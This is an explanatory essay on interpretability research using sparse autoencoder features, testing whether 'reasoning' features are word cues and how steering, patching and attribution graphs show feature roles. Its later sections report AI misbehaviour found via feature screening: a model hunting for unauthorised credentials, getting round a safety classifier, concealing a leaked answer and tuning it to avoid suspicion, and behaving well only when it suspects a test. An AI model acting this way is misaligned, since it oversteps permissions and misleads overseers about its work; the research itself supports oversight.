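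For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, inserting tokens raised the median activation from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 on reasoning text. The mean rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but a few features with very large values dominate the mean.

Some of these activations may not be errors. *Beyond Token Scale* contrasts a traveller who finds a route blocked and tries another, in a sentence without the word "wait", with the request "Please wait by the entrance". When "Wait" opens a sentence, the model's vector there can't reflect whether a correction or a request follows, since it depends only on the text so far. If a correction usually follows, the model may represent a likely correction, and a feature for that would be active even when none comes. The insertion test counts this against the feature. Still, an activation on "wait" alone, in text the model is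 reading, can't show that anyone changed their mind.

### Searching for counterexamples

Across the 14 main configurations, 364 candidates were context-dependent, so inserted tokens barely affected them. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of these, up to 20 per configuration, with the help of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. For each feature, Gemini:

1. read the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating passages, and proposed what the feature detects;
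2. wrote five texts without reasoning that fit this description, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages in different words;
3. repeated this for up to ten rounds, until it had three successes of each kind;
4. classified the feature as genuine or as a confound.

A text without reasoning counted as a success if it raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted as a success if the feature's activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

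Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine and labeled 236 of them confounds with high confidence. The same procedure found no genuine features among another 117 from Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models.

Some of the examples are convincing. One feature in Gemma 3 4B seemed to detect the working through of arithmetic problems. But it responded to "I need to" and "I should" in instructions for setting an alarm clock, and it did not respond to a paraphrase that left out the word "I", even though the paraphrase showed step by step how to divide four bananas between two friends. Another feature activated at the start of almost any sentence beginning "First, I need to", including one about coring an apple.

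### Why sparsity might favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such results. They model the activation vector during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The second part represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length, or "energy" as the researchers call it, of b². They assume an ideal dictionary with one feature for each direction, all at right angles, and an L1 penalty of weight λ.

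In this setting, the L1 penalty reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero, as in the earlier discussion of shrinkage. The cue has a single large coefficient, so it loses little. The varying part has k − 1 coefficients with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), which gets smaller as the number of directions grows. The cut-off stays where it is. Dividing the cut-off by the typical size gives

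u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

and the theorem states that the energy recovered from the varying part is, on average, at most

b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

Take b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so that the cut-off is 0.2, and give the cue a strength of 1. Both parts then start with an energy of 1. The proof also contains an exact formula for the average, which shows that the bound is rather generous:

| Directions, k − 1 | Typical coefficient | u | Bound on recovered energy | Exact average | Energy recovered from the cue |
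|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 | 0.64 |
| 225 | 0.067 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.64 |

With 225 directions, the SAE keeps nearly two thirds of the cue's energy and loses almost everything else. Anyone comparing reasoning with other text would find a feature for "wait" and nothing for the reasoning around it. The researchers prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. With 100 active features and variation spread over 10,000 directions, the SAE recovers at most 22% of the varying energy on average.

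The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the varying part has no preferred direction. If changes of mind share a direction however they are worded, that direction is as stable as the cue, and an SAE can represent it just as efficiently. The theorem shows what happens when reasoning has no stable direction, but doesn't establish whether it has one. The backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found suggests that some kinds of reasoning do. The exact formula also doesn't apply to the Gemma 3 SAEs in the experiments, which use JumpReLU rather than an L1 penalty, although they too drop small coefficients. Ma and colleagues present the analysis as a motivation for their tests, and say that it leaves out most of how SAEs train.

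### A steering result that the abstract understates

In a small additional experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its top three features for s1K. Like Galichin's team, they used twice the highest observed activation.

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

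In their abstract, Ma and colleagues describe the effects of steering these three features as "minimal changes", and their summary for lay readers says that changing the features has little effect on benchmark performance. That is true only of the third feature. Steering the first cut accuracy on GPQA by 24 points, and steering the second cut it by almost 18. Two of the three results are below 25%, the score expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. The steered model probably often failed to produce a usable answer.

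So at this strength, at least two of the features have a substantial effect on the model. This doesn't show that they are reasoning features, because steering this strong might disrupt the model whatever the direction represents. The experiment also doesn't refute the gains that Galichin's team reported, because it used a different model and selection method. The highest-ranked features may also be the wrong ones to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that replacing the lower half of a top-ranked set with features drawn partly from further down the ranking sometimes improved steering.

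### How much "none of 248" proves

A search for counterexamples can refute the claim that a feature *always* tracks reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often the feature fails to do so on ordinary text, which an investigator reading transcripts needs to know.

The search is also very hard to pass. Karne chose content features that responded to the same content in English and Russian, yet they missed 14.8% of English paraphrases at one layer. If a feature fails on 15% of paraphrases, independently each time, ten rounds of five paraphrases will turn up at least three failures about 99% of the time. Such a feature would be quite useful, but it would almost certainly fail this part of the test. Ma and colleagues ran the search only on candidate reasoning features. Running it on features with an uncontroversial meaning, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge, would show whether any feature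 can pass.

However, according to an appendix, three quarters of the features needed no more than two rounds of search, which means that at least three of at most ten attempts of each kind succeeded. (The appendix covers 153 features, described as all those from the main experiments, but the results tables add up to 248.) A feature that can be fooled this quickly on purpose is probably fooled by accident too, and it would be surprising if ordinary text never did so.

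Some of the counterexamples are debatable. In one of the texts "without reasoning", a narrator hiding from guards needs to reach a ventilation shaft and plans to open its grate with a small knife. Many people would call this reasoning, because the narrator has a goal and plans steps towards it. Instructions for assembling a bookshelf, which appear several times, are a similar case. A feature for planning ought to respond to them, but the test marks it as a confound if it does.

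The paraphrases also have problems. In one original passage, the writer decides which aspects of AI ethics to consider and in what order. The paraphrase is a single sentence stating that ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data. It keeps the conclusion but omits the deliberation, so the feature's failure to activate on it may have been correct. Gemini proposed the descriptions, wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification, so nothing in the procedure would catch a mistake like this.

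The excerpts were only 64 tokens long, or roughly 50 words, which further limits the results. Investigators most want to detect the kind of reasoning in which a model notices on page three that its assumption on page one was wrong, and no excerpt of this length could contain it. A feature that needs that much context might never have reached the top 100.

The tests don't settle whether the 46 features from Galichin's team track reasoning. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but selected features by Cohen's d, so the two sets may not overlap much. Among their candidates from this SAE, 77% were at least weakly token-driven on s1K and 59% on General Inquiry, and none of the 40 they examined further passed. That is a reason to be suspicious of the 46, particularly because ReasonScore starts from a list of words. Running the same tests on those features would be straightforward.

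### Varying the words and the reasoning separately

*Beyond Token Scale*, by Wang and colleagues, comes closer to measuring error rates. It tests whether SAEs trained on chunks of text detect reasoning better than SAEs trained on single tokens. The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and studied five kinds of reasoning: causal explanation, planning, backtracking, reasoning from an assumption, and induction. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote 500 passages of each kind. The researchers used 400 of each kind to choose one feature per SAE for that kind, and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded it.

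Two new versions of each test passage were created only after the features and thresholds were fixed. One version kept the reasoning but avoided the words that usually accompany it, and the other kept those words but removed the reasoning. When passages backtracked without the usual words, the features from the two token-level SAEs detected the backtracking in under 5% of them. The feature from an SAE that encodes the average vector of a whole chunk detected it in 66%.

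The overall score averages the detection rate on the first version and the rejection rate on the second, so a detector that gives the same answer for every passage scores 50%. The token-level features also did poorly on this measure, with the BatchTopK features scoring 46.6% and the temporal SAE features 25.9%. Yet the temporal SAE had the highest detection rate on the original passages, which contained both the words and the reasoning, so an investigator who had seen only that result would have picked the worst detector.

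The comparison is not quite fair to the token-level SAEs, because the researchers removed the very words that had activated those SAEs' features from the first version and added such words to the second. Scoring also affected the results. When they averaged the BatchTopK activations over chunks and reset the thresholds, the backtracking feature rejected 24 percentage points more of the passages that had only the words, but detected 31 points fewer of the originals. Still, these features clearly depended on the words. The 66% was measured while a model read stories about people who change their plans, so it does not show whether the same feature is active when the model revises its own plan.

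The same design would work for the invented pump case. Suppose the model writes "Wait, three of these tests failed" before it drafts the report, and a feature labelled "self-correction" has an activation of 8 on "Wait". The investigator could collect 20 passages in which a model corrects itself without words like "wait", and 20 in which it uses such words without correcting anything. If the feature is active on 17 of the first set and 2 of the second, the label has some support. If the counts are reversed, the feature is no more informative than a text search for "wait".

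Comparing good reasoning with bad reasoning, instead of with unrelated text, removes some of these confounds but introduces others. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 reasoning traces that had earned a high reward in training and 1,000 that had earned a low one. A selected group of features separated the two sets into clusters with a score of 0.79, where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and 0 means complete overlap. The whole dictionary scored 0.005.

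Nagilla and colleagues then checked what else distinguished the two sets. A simple classifier based on word and phrase counts achieved an AUC of 0.75 on unseen traces. Three facts about form (length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer) gave 0.70, with a wide margin of error. Of the good traces, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and the good traces were typically more than twice as long. A public SAE trained on ordinary text did not separate the sets at all. They conclude that their features mostly track whether the solution is complete. The study was small, with very brief SAE training and no repeated runs, but its checks take very little work, and anyone who selects reasoning features contrastively could run them first.

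### Reasoning spread over many features

All these tests check for a single feature that tracks reasoning. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out reasoning spread over many features, or features that respond partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning behind it. Their theorem suggests the first possibility, since the varying part of the vector lies in many directions at once.

There is some evidence that a whole dictionary holds more information than any one of its features. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on all the features of a token-level SAE. These classifiers beat a naive baseline by 16 percentage points at judging whether steps in MATH-500 solutions were correct, and by 12 points at judging whether they were logical.

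A classifier over thousands of features is useful for detection, but it is about as opaque as a linear probe on the model's own activation vectors. It loses much of what made SAEs attractive, since an investigator can no longer read one feature's label and check its examples. The classifier can also rely on the same shortcuts as a single feature. If correct steps tend to be longer or contain more equations, it will use those cues, so it needs the same tests with the cues removed and the reasoning kept.

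## What interventions on features show about their role

A feature's label can pass every test even if the model never uses what the feature represents. To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers change its activation while the model runs and compare the result with an unmodified run.

### Changing a feature while the model runs

To intervene on a feature, a researcher changes the activation vector x at the SAE's layer along the feature's decoder direction d, then runs the remaining layers on the result. Steering adds γd to x, where γ is a chosen number that can be negative. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution, fd, where f is the feature's activation. Patching replaces f with f*, the feature's activation in another run, for example on a different prompt.

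In the earlier three-number example, x is (4.1, 5.2, 2.4), and the first feature has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 5:

| Intervention | Formula | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, γ = 10 | x' = x + γd | (10.1, 13.2, 2.4) |
| Ablation | x' = x − fd | (1.1, 1.2, 2.4) |
| Patching, f* = 2 | x' = x + (f* − f)d | (2.3, 2.8, 2.4) |

Ablating a feature does nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive, while steering changes the model's activation vector whether or not the feature is active. Steering is often applied at every token, and it can push the vector to values it would never take without intervention.

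Running the model once for every feature is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effect of ablation from a gradient. They choose an output score m, such as the log-probability of the word "reliably" in the invented pump report, and calculate g, the rate at which m changes with each number in x. The estimated contribution of a feature is

f × (d · g)

If g is (0.1, 0.3, 0), then d · g is 0.3 and the estimate is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so ablation should lower m by about 1.5. One backward pass gives g, which can be used for every feature. But the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as the activation falls from 5 to zero. If the feature has its full effect at any activation above 3, the slope at 5 is zero, so the estimate is zero even though ablation would remove the whole effect.

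These methods support different claims about a transcript. If ablating a feature changes the output, that is evidence that the feature affected the model's behaviour on that transcript. Steering shows only that the feature's direction *can* affect behaviour, since it may add something that was absent from the original run. Patching can also support the claim that the model represents a concept, if the two prompts differ in little besides that concept. A gradient estimate is a reason to try an ablation.

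None of these interventions shows by itself that the model was reasoning with the feature's concept. A deception feature, for example, could also affect the pump report by triggering a habit of writing sales phrases.

### Features that detect and features that change the output

A feature's label usually describes what the encoder detects, but an intervention tests what the decoder writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately for 100 random features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They first found the 20 tokens that each feature's written direction favours, using the matrix that turns the model's final vector into predictions of the next token. Each feature then got two scores:

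- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on its list of 20.
- The output score comes from steering the feature hard on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"). If the best-ranked token on the list has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, its value is (1 − r/V) × p. The output score is how much steering raises this value.

In the first half of the model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored highly on both.

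A feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features with fairly high scores on both could still have odd effects, such as one for "contact" that filled the text with "lenses" when steered.

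Steering a feature that reliably detects deception may only make the model continue as if it had just read about deception. A feature with a low output score can still have a role in the model's reasoning. A feature in the middle of the model can act through later features, and it can contribute to a lie without making the word "deception" more likely.

The choice of features clearly affects how well steering works. Arad and colleagues report that choosing features by output score made steering two to three times as effective as in the published results for AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In their own runs, choosing features this way raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Instructing the model in the prompt scores higher, at about 1.07.

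### Patching step-by-step reasoning into a plain run

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, used patching to ask whether prompting a model to reason in steps changes its internal computation. They gave two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, school mathematics problems from GSM8K in two formats. The plain prompt contained only the problem. The chain-of-thought prompt put three worked examples in front of it. At the last token of the prompt, in layer 2, they copied feature activations from the chain-of-thought run into the plain run, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

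Δ log P = log P(answer, patched) − log P(answer, unpatched)

In the larger model, patching features mostly raised the log-probability. With one of the dictionaries, patching just two features raised it by more than 3. In the smaller model the effect varied widely and was often negative, so Chen and colleagues conclude that patching helps only when the model is large enough.

In one study, researchers patched the features that differed most between two runs, and patched random features as a control. In the larger model the random features often did better, in one case raising the log-probability of the answer by 4.3 compared with 1.2. If the logarithms are natural, this made the answer about 74 times as likely, rather than about 3 times. The researchers take this to mean that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. If so, the most conspicuous features in a transcript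 are a poor guide to what the model is using.

The worked examples also show the model what an answer looks like, so the patched features might just encode that a number comes next, raising the probability of the right number along with all the others. The paper also describes training a separate dictionary for each prompt format, so feature 500 in one need not correspond to feature 500 in the other. If the patched values were moved between dictionaries, they would land on unrelated features, which might explain why randomly chosen features did so well. The experiment is decent evidence that something in the state at layer 2 affects the larger model's answer, but weak evidence that it is reasoning.

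### When raising and lowering a feature have the same effect

A feature for a bad action can be active without pushing the model towards that action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment that shows this. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. Researchers resampled the continuation many times while steering with a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code".

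Negative steering reduced the search for credentials. The model no longer considered inspecting the memory of running programs and worked on the task by ordinary means. Moderate positive steering also reduced the search, but because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. This happened well below the strengths at which the output becomes incoherent, so damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

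In some other settings, moderate positive steering made the bad action more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic believes that such features encode both the content of the action and a negative judgement of it, so weak steering makes the model consider the action and strong steering makes it refuse. The ten emotion directions closest to this feature were all negative and agitated. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but even these overlapped with it by only 0.13.

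Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose that the feature makes the idea more likely to occur to the model, and also makes the model more likely to refuse once it has:

| Activation | Idea occurs | Refusal if it does | Bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| 8 | 90% | 90% | 9% |

When the feature's activation starts at 4, a researcher who only ablates it will conclude that it promotes the action, while one who only steers it upwards will conclude that it prevents the action. Transcripts in which the activation is 8 are mostly refusals. An activation therefore doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect, and a single intervention shows it only for a change of that size from that starting point.

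The effect can also differ from what a label suggests. In another experiment on the same model, Anthropic steered with directions for emotions, which it had derived from stories about characters who feel them. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, more frequent, apparently because the model deliberated less before it acted. Steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. The effects of individual SAE features also often changed during the model's later training, so a steering result from one version may not hold for the next.

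### Suppressing the suspicion of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an attempt to measure this effect by suppressing directions that might represent the suspicion. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", "fantasy / fiction" and "living in a simulation or dream". Another four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as a description of a fictional scenario and a description of a real one.

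The main test had 100 scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less frequent. Suppressing some of them also led the model to misbehave, usually in up to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% or 9%. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% without steering.

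As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This had a smaller effect on the remarks and produced no bad actions, so suppression at this strength doesn't always make the model misbehave. The control is imperfect because a model may be more sensitive to features relevant to the scenario, whatever they represent. A stricter control would suppress unrelated features that disrupt the model's reasoning as badly as the features being tested.

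Anthropic takes the results to mean that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but also discusses other explanations. In one steered transcript, the model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Steering might have degraded its reasoning, or put it into a mode where it takes every action the scenario offers. The suppressed directions might also partly represent ethical behaviour, although nothing in their labels or examples suggests this. In a different scenario, with "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, the model used data marked as off limits while stating that this broke the rules, so at least in that case it could still identify what was allowed.

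The effect also depended on the test. The rate of bad actions rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

In a separate analysis without interventions, the researchers took ten responses from an earlier version of the model to each of the 100 main scenarios and tried to predict from four of the SAE features which responses would be bad. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance. So an intervention can show that a feature is able to change behaviour even if its natural activation is a poor predictor of what the model will do in a given transcript.

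### Tracing a chain of features

Intervening on one feature at a time doesn't show how features interact. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the model's prediction of the next token.

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons that processes every token separately. The method replaces these blocks with features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained to predict a block's output from its input rather than to reconstruct a single vector. In this version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The features and the original attention layers form a replacement model. On text where the next token was not too obvious, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token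 as the original half the time.

That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers make two corrections. They fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model, and they add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt. With attention fixed, the contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is a simple product:

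A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the strength of the connection. A target's incoming contributions add up to its pre-activation. A "Texas" feature with a pre-activation of 6 might get 4 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and 1 from an error node. The last part has no explanation, because error nodes have no labels and no inputs.

The researchers then discard weak nodes and connections, group features with similar meanings, and treat the graph as a hypothesis. To test such hypotheses, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it much better than the size of its activation did, which is another reason not to judge a feature's importance by its activation.

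Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. In one case, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This swap is far more informative than an ablation, because damage alone would be unlikely to make the model name California's capital.

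### Planning a rhyme

The same paper may have the best evidence that features can reveal a reasoning step the model hasn't written down. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. This suggests that the model had candidate rhymes before it started the line, rather than looking for one only at the end.

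Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the two features and added one for "green" at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that the line led to "habit" instead. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, usually with a sentence that fit it, such as "And all the world is wet and green."

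This comes close to showing that the model reasons with a concept. The features represent a word the model has yet to write, and changing them alters both that word and the words leading up to it, as the hypothesis predicts. The claim that the model chose a rhyme early is also modest. Showing that a model planned to deceive a buyer would require the same kind of evidence about a much vaguer concept. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

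### Where the graphs fail

Attribution graphs leave out some of the model's computation. They hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. For a multiple-choice question with the answer "B", Ameisen and colleagues got a graph in which the model answers "B" because it attends to option B, but the graph doesn't show how the model determined that option B was right. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong post, also describes error nodes as having a non-trivial share of the influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

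The features in a graph can also produce the right answer through different steps from the model's. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, another LessWrong post, tests the method on a toy model whose workings are known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. Ameisen and colleagues found that perturbing the corrected replacement model and perturbing the original model had similar effects one layer later, but that the differences grew over further layers. Interventions on the original model are therefore essential, and outside researchers can now run them too. Neuronpedia reports that several groups have rebuilt the method for open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

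### Unnatural strengths and backup routes

Many of these experiments set features to much stronger activations than the model produces on its own. To turn a request for an antonym into one for a synonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation. The steering experiments on reasoning features used twice the highest recorded activation. At such strengths, the vector may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, so they may not respond as they would to an ordinary activation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effect without badly damaging the output, and says that the field needs more systematic methods. Results across many strengths, including natural ones, are much more informative than one result at the strength that worked best.

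Ablation stays closer to the model's normal states, but it can miss features that matter. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes to the answer on almost every prompt. Even in the Dallas example, "Dallas" connects to "Austin" directly as well as through "Texas". Suppose a model writes a false sentence whenever the total support for that sentence exceeds 3, and two features each contribute 4. Removing either one leaves 4, so the model still writes the sentence, and an investigator who tests the features separately will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would prevent the sentence. Later layers can also compensate for a missing contribution, an effect known as self-repair.

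A dictionary can split one concept across several features, so intervening on a single feature may miss part of the concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A dictionary may well split a more complex concept such as deception too. Because of this splitting, the researchers usually intervene on groups of features.

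For the pump report, an investigator could ablate the deception feature and its close neighbours at their natural strength, then resample the report many times. Suppose the false sentence appears in 70 of 100 unmodified reports, in 20 of 100 after this ablation, and in 68 of 100 after ablating unrelated features of equal strength. In that case, the deception group helps produce the sentence. To test whether the sentence depends on the buyer's ignorance, the investigator could patch in the group's activations from a run in which the buyer already has the test log. If the model then reports the three failures, that is considerably better evidence of an intent to mislead than an activation of 8.

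## How developers use feature activations to investigate frontier models

A developer training a frontier model can't run ablations on every transcript. Training also produces far more transcripts than people can read, and nobody knows in advance which ones contain misbehaviour. Feature activations take less compute than ablations, because the model computes its activation vectors anyway and the encoder needs only one pass. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report on testing published with the model), Anthropic described using feature activations to look for misbehaviour in training transcripts.

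### Screening the training transcripts

The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through a snapshot of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. To choose features, they had an automated system build contrastive pairs of texts for a list of concepts: reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress. A hypothetical pair for deception could be a test report that hides three failures and one that admits them. The researchers also added features that stood out in individual transcripts.

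The screening then had five steps:

1. The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's maximum activation in each transcript.
2. They flagged a transcript if this maximum fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
3. A system based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters.
4. The researchers removed clusters where the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and filtered the rest for notable or concerning behaviour.
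5. People reviewed the most concerning clusters.

Fiction is a known problem in interpreting feature activations. Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on how the model internally conflates roleplay with deception.

The 99th percentile threshold limits how many transcripts one feature flags, but the total grows with the number of features. Fifty independent features would flag about 40% of harmless transcripts at least once, so the later steps have to filter these out. Removing whole clusters saves time but can hide rare cases. If the model reads about fraud in 300 flagged transcripts and also misleads the user in one of them, removing the cluster may discard that one too.

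Features are most interesting when they reveal something the text doesn't show, but a filter for concerning behaviour presumably relies on the text. A transcript with a very active deception feature and nothing visibly wrong would probably look like a false alarm. The pipeline is therefore likely to be better at finding visible misbehaviour in a large collection than at finding hidden intentions.

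In one published example, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for, and eventually found, files about how its task would be scored. In another, features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active while it got around the limits of its tools. Anyone who read the model's commands could have noticed both behaviors, but the features helped people find transcripts they might otherwise never have opened.

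Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the screening revealed, but never used feature activations as a direct training signal. If training had penalised the deception feature, the model might have learned to deceive without activating it. Fixing problems found through features creates the same pressure, but much more weakly, because undetected problems remain in the training.

### A guilt feature and some emptied files

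One flagged task was a code change that involved deleting files. A bug in the training scenario left the model without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered emptying the files.

The plan produced a valid solution, but Anthropic was concerned about rewarding it. Anthropic interpreted the model as ignoring an implied restriction and internally representing this as morally wrong. If so, training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore instructions in other situations.

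If the label is right, the activation is evidence that the model represented guilt or wrongdoing. A plan to empty some files contains no obvious cue for either, so the activation is more interesting than that of a guilt feature on a novel. But the feature might respond more broadly to settling for a poor substitute, or to failing to do what someone asked. People often apologise in such situations, so a feature learned from their writing could easily combine them with guilt. The model might also have represented how a user would react to finding the emptied files.

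The missing tool was an accident, so the model was not breaking an actual rule. It would be useful to rerun the task with a note saying that emptying the files is fine. If the feature stayed equally active, it would not be tracking the lack of permission. The system card reports no experiment in which researchers changed this feature during the task, so the feature's effect on the model's choice is unknown. The model may have emptied the files simply because that was the closest it could get to deleting them.

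### Policy violations in a workaround

The blocked-permission episode was an earlier example of features that are active without a cue in the wording. In that episode, a safety classifier, a separate system that checks what the model does, stopped the model from writing a risky setting into a script. The model agreed with the block but then left a place where the user could add the setting, with a comment explaining how. The classifier blocked that version too, and the model wrote a clean script.

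A "policy violation" feature was active when the model first tried to include the setting and again when it accepted the block. The model did not mention policy violations, evasion or secrecy in the comment, but several features related to evasion and secrecy were active while it was writing, along with another policy violation feature.

This is fairly good evidence that the model represented its plan as a way round the classifier, because several features with related labels were active together and the plan was in fact a way round it. However, some of the activation may have come from the earlier text. The model had just read that its action was blocked and had written that the block was appropriate, and attention can carry such information forward, as it did when a coffee feature activated on "Africa". Researchers could check this by having the model write the same comment in a session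 where nothing had been blocked.

It is harder to tell whether the model thought it was doing something wrong. Anthropic thinks the feature's activation when the model acknowledged the block suggests that the model genuinely recognized the action was disallowed. It thinks the features active during the workaround track circumvention, but not a belief that circumvention was wrong. The activations alone don't distinguish these readings. The distinction comes from the model's written agreement with the block and from an activation verbalizer, which translated the model's internal state into text describing the workaround as legitimate.

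The secrecy features also seem inconsistent with a comment that openly told the user what to do. Perhaps the model represented hiding the setting from the classifier and not from the user, but an activation can't show who something is being hidden from.

In the transcript where the model searched for login credentials, the "unsafe and risky code" feature was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model suggested one of its riskiest steps. The model kept searching while the feature was inactive, so inactivity at a given token didn't mean that the model had stopped acting dangerously. Neither the features nor the verbalizer gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong.

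Other features in that transcript seemed to track persistence after failure and the discovery of something valuable. Anthropic's researchers speculate that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. The steering experiments on this transcript are evidence that the "unsafe and risky code" feature can affect the search, but the system card reports none for the workaround.

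### An answer the model wasn't supposed to see

In a third episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak. It also widened the answer's margin of error, reasoning in writing that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

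The features changed as the episode went on:

| Moment | Active features |
|---|---|
| The model writes the broad search | None that concerned the researchers |
| The answer appears | Cheating, having privileged information, "point of no return" |
| The model reasons that its actions were unintentional | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
| The model widens the margin of error | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

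A change within one transcript is more informative than a single activation, because the model, task and format stay the same. A background level of activation common to all agent transcripts can't explain why the cheating features became active only after the leak. But the text then contained the forbidden answer, and the model began to write about having seen it, so the features may have been responding to these cues.

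Anthropic says the lack of concerning features during the search suggests that the leak was accidental. Their absence would be strong evidence if the same features had been active in other cases where a model deliberately wrote a search that was too broad, but the system card does not report such a comparison. A deliberate search could look just like a careless one, and might activate a narrower feature that nobody was monitoring. The model was working on an unrelated problem at the time, which is at least as good a reason to believe the leak was an accident.

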